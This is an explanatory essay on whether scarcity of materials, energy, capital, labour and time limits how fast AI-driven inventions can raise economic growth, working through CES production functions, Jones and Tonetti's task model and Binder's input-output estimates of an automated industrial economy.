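# Physical Resource Scarcity as a Limit on How Fast AI-Driven Innovation Reaches the Economy

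## The argument and the economics behind it

In the debate over how artificial intelligence (AI) will change economic growth, the resource-scarcity argument holds that the economy could not put new discoveries to use as fast as AI may produce them. Proponents accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems may soon produce designs and discoveries far faster than human researchers do. But using those discoveries takes chips, metals, electricity, machinery and time, which nobody can get on demand.

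Ajeya Cotra expects that a large population of superhuman AI agents would develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, finds two claims in this forecast. The first is that AIs that automate AI research will quickly surpass human experts, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough such AIs could then build almost anything in a couple of years. This holds only if a shortage of very skilled workers is the main obstacle to new technology, and Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has checked this for specific technologies.

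### From one design to a million batteries

Suppose an AI system designs a better electric-car battery in a day. The new cell replaces the usual liquid electrolyte, which carries lithium ions between the electrodes, with a thin ceramic layer of lithium, lanthanum, zirconium and oxygen. Even with the design finished, a million cars running on it would still be a long way off.

Someone has to make prototype battery cells and test how long they last. A life test repeatedly charges and discharges a cell until it has lost a tenth of its capacity. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026), a full test runs to 1,000 cycles and takes from a few months to years.

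Carmakers then put the cell through formal qualification, which *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) divides into four rounds of samples. The A-sample is a safe working prototype of the final size. The B-sample fixes the design, C-samples come from series production, and D-samples come from production at commercial scale. The number of cells under test can rise from hundreds to tens of thousands across these rounds. Commercial qualification usually takes four years, according to a report in The Information on the battery start-up Factorial Energy.

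Frith and colleagues estimate that one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of such cells needs about 255 tonnes of lanthanum. A million large packs of 100 kilowatt-hours each total 100 GWh and would need roughly 25,500 tonnes. That is about half of what the world produced in 2019, and other industries already buy that lanthanum.

A new battery also needs a factory to make it. Early laboratory work on a battery idea costs $10,000 to $100,000, by Frith and colleagues' rough figures, while a plant that makes 4 to 20 GWh of cells a year costs $1 billion to $10 billion and can take several years to start production. Even a working plant has limited output. Malik, Bertens and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A strategic approach to evaluating battery innovation investments* that a modern 50 GWh factory at full output can supply about 500,000 large packs a year.

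According to *The A-Sample* (2022), by the battery developer SES AI, the whole process up to the start of production often takes more than ten years. A developer has some reason to stress how hard its job is, and the steps can overlap, since a confident firm can start on the plant before the last samples pass. Still, finishing the design in a day instead of five years would not by itself shorten any of the later steps.

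### Ideas, inputs and production

The battery design is the only input in this example that any number of factories can use at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a founding paper of modern growth economics, Paul Romer calls an input rival if one firm's use of it rules out another's. Lanthanum and time on a testing machine are both rival. The design is non-rival because ten factories can follow the same drawings, and an eleventh can follow them too without taking anything away from the others. A patent may legally bar the eleventh factory from using the design, but it does not make the design scarce.

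A production function is a formula for the most output that an economy can get from given inputs. In a general form,

Y = F(A, K, L, E, M),

where Y is annual output, A is the set of ideas in use, K is capital (machinery, buildings, chips), L is labour, E is energy and M is materials. Everything except A is rival. If a country could duplicate every factory, worker and delivery of supplies, its output would double without a single new idea. With better ideas as well, output would more than double.

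The formula doesn't specify how far A can raise output while the other inputs stay fixed, and much of the dispute is about this. In many textbook models, A multiplies the contribution of the other inputs: Y = A × F(K, L, E, M). If A rises tenfold, the same mines and factories produce ten times the output, so physical scarcity never stops growth. Anyone who makes the scarcity argument has to reject that form, at least for large improvements in A.

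Economists also separate stocks, which are amounts at a moment, from flows, which are amounts per unit of time. A battery factory belongs to the stock of capital; the 500,000 packs a year that leave it are a flow. For capital the two fit together as

K(next year) = K(this year) + I − δK(this year),

where I is the year's investment and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out. A brilliant idea can redirect investment almost at once, but it changes the capital stock only as fast as investment piles up.

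Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that the economy can produce more of it. Land is a fixed input, meaning that nobody can increase its total supply. Metals are hard to classify because they have features of both. The amount of lanthanum in the Earth's crust is fixed, for example, but companies can increase the annual supply by adding mines and refineries. Annual production is a flow, so it is a poor measure of how much remains in the ground.

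Invention is having an idea, such as a design for a new battery. Innovation is the idea's first commercial use, such as the first car on sale with that battery. Diffusion is the spread from that first car to a million others. Deployment means putting an idea to productive use, and includes both innovation and diffusion.

### The argument in four steps

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

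1. Using an idea requires rival inputs.
2. The supply of those inputs can grow only at a limited rate.
3. Better ideas cannot replace enough of them.
4. So the scarcest input limits the pace of deployment, however capable the AI.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, since even software needs servers and electricity. Premise 2 is true of any physical thing, but it is not very informative until someone quantifies the rate.

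Premise 3 is the contentious one. It concerns what economists call the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input or task can stand in for another. In the growth model of Jones and Tonetti, substitution is hard enough that unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Batteries show both the potential and the limits of substitution. The positive electrode in the first commercial lithium-ion cells, which Sony sold in 1991, was 60% cobalt by mass. A later recipe uses 6%, and when the price of cobalt approached $100,000 a tonne in 2018, Frith and colleagues report, manufacturers switched quickly to low-cobalt recipes. Better ideas did replace most of a scarce metal, though largely by using nickel instead. But as Malik and colleagues point out, a lithium-ion battery needs at least one lithium ion for every electron it stores, and no improvement within that chemistry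 can change this. A different chemistry could, but it would have material needs of its own. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on what counts as "enough".

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from these steps, often without saying which they mean. The weak conclusion is that deployment will be slower than invention. The strong conclusion is that economic growth will stay close to its historical rate, roughly 2 or 3% a year in rich countries. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reports that the 12 indicators the lab follows gave no decisive evidence of an economic transformation as of 1 July 2026. Current statistics cannot settle whether the strong conclusion is right, however, because it is a forecast about AI more capable than today's.

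A little arithmetic shows how far apart the conclusions are. Suppose the stock of ideas grows at a rate g, and every idea waits T years before anyone uses it. The ideas in use at time t are then

A(t − T) = e^(−gT) × A(t).

If AI raises g to 20% a year and the wait is ten years, the economy uses only about a seventh of the ideas it has (e^(−2) is roughly 0.14). That is a large gap between invention and deployment, so the weak conclusion holds. But after the first ten years, the ideas in use also grow by 20% a year, so a constant delay postpones the faster growth but doesn't lower its rate.

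The strong conclusion requires a limit on the rate of growth itself. Let R be the annual supply of the scarcest input and b the most output the economy can get from each unit. Output cannot exceed b × R, so in the long run it cannot grow faster than the combined growth rates of b and R. If R grows by 3% a year and b by 1%, maximum output grows by about 4% a year. If R can double every year, maximum output can too.

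The strong conclusion therefore depends on three premises beyond the four steps. First, the supply of the scarcest input must be unable to grow much faster than it did in the past, even with AI and robots doing the mining and building. Second, output per unit of that input must improve slowly. Third, the economy must already be near the ceiling, because an economy far below it could grow very fast for a while.

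Some researchers accept that physical inputs limit how fast the economy can grow and still expect extraordinary growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that the important question is whether these limits will take hold soon enough to prevent growth of around 30% a year, since nearly everyone agrees that they will take hold eventually. In their analysis, slow investment would prevent such growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the wider economy grew. They acknowledge that any acceleration might be short and might end before growth reached 30%.

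Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI industrial takeoff* that once machines do all the work, growth is limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. This restates premise 2. He estimates that speed from data on American industry, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. His disagreement with the strong conclusion is almost entirely about how fast capital can reproduce itself.

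Growth figures also don't show when any particular technology will arrive, so the battery could be late even in a booming economy. Epoch AI notes that it is hard to infer from a hundredfold rise in world output whether people would have reached other stars or learned to upload their brains.

### Fukuyama's version

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2025) put the argument to a general readership in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published on 8 October 2025 in his column at the online magazine *Persuasion*. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines smarter than people will arrive, but still doubts the forecasts he hears of 10, 15 or 20% annual growth. He reasons that humanity already has more collective brainpower than ever, so a lack of intelligence cannot be what holds growth back.

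Fukuyama's claim about materials concerns the whole economy. He writes that the planet cannot support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that at 10% annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and nearly everything else. He is arguing against explosive growth itself, which goes well beyond predicting a delay. His argument depends on the unstated assumption that resource use rises roughly in step with output.

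Fukuyama also thinks no amount of superintelligence will simulate material objects well enough to replace the trial and error through which designers have always developed individual products. He considers software a misleading example. It spreads easily because it rarely needs new, untested devices, whereas companies that make physical things find it much harder to scale up. The need for repeated trial alone supports only the weak conclusion, since every product could go through the same slow process while many more products entered it each year.

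Fukuyama also discusses social and political obstacles that are unrelated to physical supply. He argues that poor cities lack clean water because residents resist higher charges, unions protect jobs and water mafias defend their trade, even though engineers have long known what a good water system looks like. He expects huge productivity gains from AI but gives no growth forecast of his own, and someone who rejects a forecast of 20% annual growth could still expect 6%.

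### Compute, materials and energy, capital, and time

Four kinds of input matter for the argument. One is compute, the capacity of chips to run calculations, which limits the AI itself. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper on automation, this limit is an inequality: the total compute used across all tasks cannot exceed the amount available. A chip working on battery designs cannot steer a robot in a mine at the same time. The amount available can grow, though, because more chips can be added to the existing stock.

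Materials and energy are mostly flows, such as tonnes of copper or megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Producing them takes ore deposits and land, which nobody can make more of, and mines and power stations, which companies can build. Capital is the stock of mines, power stations, factories, robots and machine tools. Chips are also capital, but they deserve separate treatment because they determine how much work the AI can do. Capital is the input that can help make more of itself, so estimates of maximum growth differ more for capital than for the other inputs.

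Unlike the other resources, time can't be produced or stored. A company with more equipment can test a thousand cells side by side, but each cell still has to go through its thousand cycles. A better idea can sometimes make part of the wait unnecessary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* that conventional life-testing of 123 large cells takes 1,333 days. Their machine-learning method, the one behind the University of Michigan's figures, predicted the cells' lifetimes in 33 days with an average error of 7.2%. It still required building about half of the prototypes and running each of those for 50 cycles.

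## Complementary inputs: why the scarcest one limits output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether better ideas can replace enough of a scarce input. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms increase their use of it relative to the other by about 0.5% if σ is 0.5 and about 2% if σ is 2. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 0, one input can't replace any of the other. For example, a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a workshop that has run out of frames can't make another bicycle however many wheels it has.

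### The ceiling on output

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function keeps σ the same whatever quantities firms use. For two inputs, X and Z, it is

Y = (a × X^p + (1 − a) × Z^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much X matters. When X and Z both equal 1, a is also the share of income that X earns in a competitive market.

Let X stand for everything that AI could make abundant, with a weight of 0.9. Let Z be one scarce input with a weight of 0.1 and a supply stuck at 1. X also starts at 1, so output is 1. Now X rises a thousandfold. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1 and the formula simplifies to

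Y = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/Z).

The term 0.9/X falls to 0.0009, so output is 1/0.1009, or about 9.9. Raising X further barely increases output, because the term 0.1/Z remains and would hold output to 10 even if X were infinite.

The same thing happens at any σ below 1. The exponent p is then negative, so X^p shrinks towards zero as X grows, and only the term with Z is left:

maximum Y = (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × Z.

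At σ = 1 the CES function turns into X^0.9 × Z^0.1, which has no maximum. The results for the example are very different at different values of σ:

| σ | Output after X rises 1,000-fold | Ceiling with unlimited X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 88 | 215 |
| 0.9 | 374 | 1 billion |
| 1 | 501 | none |
| 2 | 816 | none |

At σ = 0.9, the inputs are complements and output has a ceiling, but that ceiling is a billion times the starting level, too high to constrain any economy. The scarcity argument therefore requires σ to be well below 1.

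The ceiling also rises in proportion to Z, so we can tell from a low σ which input to watch, but not how fast the economy can expand.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is built on a related idea. It is named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and leaked, destroying the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product passes through many tasks, each of which preserves some fraction of its potential value. If ten tasks each preserve 90%, only 35% of the value survives (0.9^10). Perfecting nine of them raises this to 90%, and after that only improving the tenth can raise it further. Kremer's limit arises because no task can be done better than perfectly, whereas the CES limit arises because σ is below 1, but in both cases one essential task, which economists call a weak link, can limit total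 output.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Economists call the wider pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones summarizes it by saying that growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve rather than on what we already do well. As the fast-improving parts of the economy get cheaper, people spend most of their money on the slow-improving parts, which then largely determine average growth. In the example above with σ = 0.5, X earns 90% of income at first and less than 1% after its thousandfold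 increase.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than two centuries ago. When a machine takes over a task, the economy must spread its existing machines over more tasks but can concentrate its workers on fewer. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones warned that bottlenecks might hold growth down, but allowed that growth could explode if AI took over all production of both goods and ideas.

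### How the task model works

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, set out to measure how much this mattered in the past and then to simulate the future. In their model, making anything requires a fixed set of tasks, which combine through a CES function with σ = 0.3. Within a single task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of task i = ψ_K × K_i + ψ_L × L_i.

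K_i and L_i are the capital and labour that firms assign to the task, and ψ_K and ψ_L are how much of the task one unit of each can do. A robot can fully replace a welder, but extra welding can't replace painting.

A firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply, which means when

r/ψ_K ≤ w/ψ_L,

where r is the cost of renting the machine and w is the wage. Suppose a worker who earns $20 an hour inspects 30 parts in that time, at 67 cents each. A machine that costs $30 an hour and inspects 60 parts does the job for 50 cents, so the firm buys it. If the machine could only manage 40 parts, each would cost 75 cents and the worker would keep the job. Falling machine prices, better machines and rising wages all push firms towards automation.

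The set of tasks never changes, and inventions enter as new procedures for existing tasks. Farmers, for example, have tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. This allows for a fair amount of ingenuity within a task, but it rules out redesigning production so that a troublesome task is no longer necessary.

### What automation contributed to past growth

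Jones and Tonetti use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined capital and labour. If automation happens gradually, a firm switches from a worker to a machine at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Their accounting equation is

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement).

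The baseline combines workers' improvement at their tasks with all other sources of TFP growth. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. In the calculation, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers and the baseline is no higher than −0.1%, so almost all TFP growth comes from improvements in machines.

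The paper then estimates what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the historical rate. At least 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become much better at the tasks they already did in 1950, but the remaining tasks would still have limited output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. Most growth therefore came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. The paper acknowledges that inventors would presumably have worked on different things if new tasks had been off limits, so the 87% is an accounting result rather than an estimate of how history would have gone.

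This requires knowing which tasks machines were doing in 1950, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle perform, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

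Their argument also depends on the assumption that firms, on average, automate the tasks with high labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines.

The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and worker improvement in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti conceded in their January 2026 draft that these estimates were the key "weak link" in their results. The choice of σ also matters, but less. At σ = 0.1, the growth lost by freezing automation is at least 57%. I trust the direction of the historical finding more than any of its percentages.

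### Two simulated futures

In the simulations, part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve workers. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They simulate it with two sets of numbers, one that continues the historical pattern of American private business and one in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers.

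If the historical pattern continues, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this second scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the American trend, so its dates are approximate.

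Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which workers improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the baseline case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. With the historical pattern, these three paths look the same for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from the next few decades of data which one the economy was on.

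The strength of the flywheel comes down to one number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in the baseline case settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth, set at 1% a year. If Φ is 1 or more, growth keeps accelerating. The computer-industry numbers give a Φ of about 2. The private-business numbers give 0.95, and therefore long-run growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. Even the slow simulation, then, only supports the strong conclusion for some decades.

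Because Φ is so close to 1, small changes in it greatly alter the long-run forecast. At 0.9, the formula gives growth of 9% a year instead of 19%. Φ also depends on the automation rate that came from ChatGPT. By the paper's approximate formula, halving that rate would cut Φ from about 1 to below 0.6, and long-run growth to little more than 1% a year.

The results have also changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, output in 2060 is 19% above its old trend, compared with 13% in the slow simulation of 29 March. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February, reports a 75-year delay before any explosion. In slides Jones presented on 1 May, the slow scenario barely changes, but growth in the fast one, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13%, up from 9.6% in the March draft.

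### The weak link is labour

Production in this model uses capital and labour but no land, ore or electricity, so shortages of physical resources can't limit output. The economy can always build more capital by investing a fifth of its output, but human work is scarce and improves slowly. In slides from February 2026, Jones describes talented people as the scarce input.

The model therefore supports the scarcity argument only while some essential tasks need people. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, output depends on capital alone and the model predicts infinite income, which is impossible in an economy with a finite supply of ore.

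To apply the ceiling formula to copper, we can let Z be copper, but we would need to know how easily other inputs replace it and how fast its supply can grow. Jones and Tonetti estimate neither. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. It sensibly adds that AI won't create land or natural resources, but that point needs its own evidence.

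### Evidence for a low σ

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between all the tasks in an economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. A review of many such studies by Gechert and colleagues (2022) supports an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5. In the task model, these figures are upper bounds on σ, the elasticity between tasks, because firms can replace labour with capital either by shifting between tasks or by automating a task outright, and σ covers only the shifting.

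Computers provide a second piece of evidence. As computing became much cheaper, its share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown. The decline since 2000 fits σ below 1, though the earlier rise shows that the share also depends on other things, such as firms finding new uses for computers.

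The estimates agree on a σ below 1, but the remaining range is wide enough to matter. Suppose AI does half of all the work that people do now, with unlimited productivity. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, so this covers a third of the economy. The ceiling formula, with that third in place of the weight a, gives these gains:

| σ | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

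According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay also includes a gain of 19%, but from automating half of all inputs rather than a third. The formula gives that result with σ = 0.2; with σ = 0.3 the gain would be 35%. The choice of σ hardly matters for software, which is about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3.

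All of these calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The studies cover ordinary changes in wages, prices and equipment, but the CES function holds σ constant even through a thousandfold change. Firms facing a change that large would have far more reason to redesign what they do, which could raise σ. But they might also run out of easy substitutions, which would lower it.

### Objections from people who expect faster growth

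Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the historical accounting very reasonable but doubts that the simulations will change any optimist's mind. His best objection is that firms would aim their AI researchers at bottlenecks, because whoever fixes one can make a great deal of money, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern. Past inventors had the same incentive, and the historical automation rate already includes whatever they achieved. The objection therefore holds only if AI is better than they were at fixing bottlenecks in particular, which is plausible for some tasks but much less obvious for others, such as caring for a patient with dementia.

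Coey also notes that the model can't represent AI improving itself, since it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. He suggests adding digital workers as a third input, whose stock grows through investment in AI. That would ease the labour shortage in any task people can do at a computer, but physical tasks would still need people or robots. He adds that the model only lets machines replace people, while better tools may also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks. He acknowledges that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

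He was responding to the January draft. The version released 18 days after his post includes the computer-industry simulation, which partly addresses his complaint that historical averages may be a poor guide to AI. That version still has only one stock of ideas.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, raises a different objection, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the gap to robots, which he expects to do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. He reads Jones's slow scenario as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. He thinks Jones's model would produce growth close to his own forecast if it used his dates.

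If so, the two of them disagree mainly about when robots will arrive, which the economics of weak links can't settle. But the claim about σ is too strong. The blogger himself expects weak links after 2030, mostly of other kinds, such as limits on energy. How much those limits hold back output would still depend on an elasticity, but it would be the one between energy and everything else, and studies of capital and labour are no guide to its value.

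### What Jones concedes

Jones is more open to faster growth than his simulations might suggest. In a 2025 talk, he said he gave OpenAI's o1 Pro model a problem in growth theory that had taken him a couple of hours at a whiteboard. The model returned the right answer in five minutes, though he admitted that he was lucky the first time and that it makes mistakes. He said he found the case for faster growth persuasive over the next 25 years, though not necessarily the next five, and he treated continued 2% growth as the worst case.

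According to the blog Future Economist, Jones told an audience in Berkeley that technologists had been right about how AI would develop over the past few years but might be overlooking obstacles to its widespread use. His standard example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In his slides from May, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

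## Capital: how fast machines can build more machines

Jones and Tonetti's model has no limit on growth once machines can do every essential task, but a real economy would. Under full automation, when machines can do every task in production, including physical ones, the most obvious limit is capital. Building new factories, power stations and robots requires the output of existing factories, which can make only so much in a year.

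If a society's factories, trains and mines doubled overnight today, it wouldn't have enough workers to run them, according to *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A fully automated economy could build the workers too, so output could keep growing in proportion to capital.

### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital, much as a farmer can eat corn or plant it. Let κ be the capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by annual output. The economy saves and invests a share s of its output, and δ is, as before, the fraction of capital that wears out each year. A capital stock K then produces K/κ of output, investment is sK/κ, and wear takes away δK. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

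g = s/κ − δ.

With a capital-to-output ratio of 3 and annual depreciation of 5%, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 1.7% a year and doubles in about 42 years. If it saves half, growth rises to 11.7%. If it saves everything, growth reaches 28% and output doubles in about two and a half years. Saving five times as much multiplies growth by 17 because the first 15% of output saved only replaces worn-out capital.

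Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = AK, where A is output per unit of capital. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is sceptical of projections based on such models, though its author still expects AI to bring a step change in the pace of progress. The model's weakness is that growth stays at 28% only if people keep saving everything and κ stays at 3 however large the economy gets.

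The ratio of 3 also describes a whole economy, including its houses, shops and hospitals. An economy trying to expand as fast as possible would build few of those. Most of its capital would help to make more capital, so its ratio could be much lower. To find out how much lower, we need to know what each industry buys and what equipment it uses.

### Binder's calculation, step by step

Binder works this out from American government data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series he posted on internet forums. The series has not been peer reviewed, and he acknowledges that AI systems wrote much of the appendices. In May 2026 he revised his robot and compute figures, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

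Binder starts with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as how many dollars of steel go into a dollar of cars. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, by Binder's account, came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

The next step is to account for the equipment and buildings each industry needs to produce a dollar of annual output, and for how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%. Industry also depends on public roads, water systems and power utilities. Including these raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

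Then comes the condition for steady growth. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, each industry's output has to cover the inputs that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital:

x = Ux + Dx + gCx.

Here x is the list of industry outputs. U, D and C are tables that give, for each dollar of output, the inputs used up, the capital that needs replacing each year and the capital stock in use. There is only one growth rate g at which every industry produces something and nothing goes to waste. This rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow with those production methods.

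How fast an economy can grow depends on its mix of industries. Suppose an economy makes only machinery and steel. Its machinery makers produce $100 worth of machines a year, using $30 worth of steel and a stock of $100 worth of machines. Making that steel takes another $60 worth of machines, which brings the total stock to $160. If a tenth of all machines wears out each year, $16 of the new machinery replaces them and the other $84 expands the stock, so the economy grows by 53% a year. Now add shoe factories with another $160 worth of machines. Replacements take $32, and the remaining $68 has to expand a stock of $320, so growth drops to 21%. The machines are as good as before, but growth is slower because half of them make shoes, which aren't used to build more machines.

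The American economy has a great many shoe factories, in this sense, and few machinery makers. In Binder's calculation the fastest-growing economy looks very different:

| Sector | Share of US output now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
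| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

He warns against taking the exact shares literally, because they use today's prices and a shift this large would change them.

### How fast it could grow

Automated workers cost money too. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works nearly around the clock. If that work is worth $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Every automated worker, at a desk or on a building site, also needs compute, and the amount is much less certain than the price of a robot. At his central estimates, robot makers and data centres together account for only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy.

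The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week factories run. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these rates, with doubling times in brackets:

| Use of existing plant | Central costs | Robots and compute ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 a year (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full output on existing shifts | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
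| Every hour of every week | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

These rates compound continuously, so output growing at 0.56 a year is about 75% higher after twelve months. In the one-good formula with 5% depreciation, that rate corresponds to a capital-output ratio of about 1.6 instead of 3.

The rates are calculated as if a machine ages at the same speed however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output, the round-the-clock rate of 79% would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower.

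The cost of automated labour matters more than Binder suggests in his article for general readers, where he writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In his own table, that rise cuts the growth rate at current hours from 0.56 to 0.33 and adds almost a year to the doubling time. The economy would still double every two years, which is extremely fast by historical standards.

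Binder also allows for poorer ore, more expensive energy and the time it takes to build things, which together lower the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.59. Other countries' data give similar results. With free labour and a coarser set of 45 industries, the rate is 0.54 in the United States, 0.39 in Germany and 0.68 in France. Britain and Ireland are outliers, at 0.92 and 1.14, but he sets both aside because of problems with their data. In Ireland, multinationals book profits that have little to do with the factories there.

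### How much people would save

All of these rates are upper limits because they assume that nobody consumes anything. According to Binder, if the economy reinvests half its output, it doubles every 20 months, and so does the flow of goods and services to people.

A common way to choose a savings rate is the Ramsey model, which weighs consumption now against greater consumption later. The best growth rate in that model is

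(r − ρ)/η,

where r is the return on capital, here the Von Neumann rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people care about later years, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In a survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues (2018), the average for η was 1.35. Binder's example, whose figures fit an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10%, brings growth down from 0.59 to 0.32 a year. Output then doubles in 2.2 years. Applying the same two values to the tenfold-cost rate of 0.33 gives about 0.15, before any allowance for ore or construction time, and a doubling time of four and a half years.

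Competition gives him a reason to expect higher saving than this. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does and the other reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. Countries that fear each other, or firms that compete for the same market, might feel they have to limit their consumption. This is plausible for an arms race. But someone has to own the machines, and a family or pension fund that owns part of a rapidly growing fortune has good reason to spend some of it.

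Low saving alone could keep growth near its historical rate in the one-good economy. Saving 20% of output gives annual growth of 1.7% if the ratio of capital to output is 3, but 8.3% if the ratio is 1.5. In Binder's more detailed model, with plants staffed around the clock, energy output still doubles in under six years when people consume 80% of GDP. So low saving would keep growth near its historical rate only if capital stays expensive relative to what it produces. That could happen if people spent their new wealth mainly on things that need a lot of capital, such as large houses.

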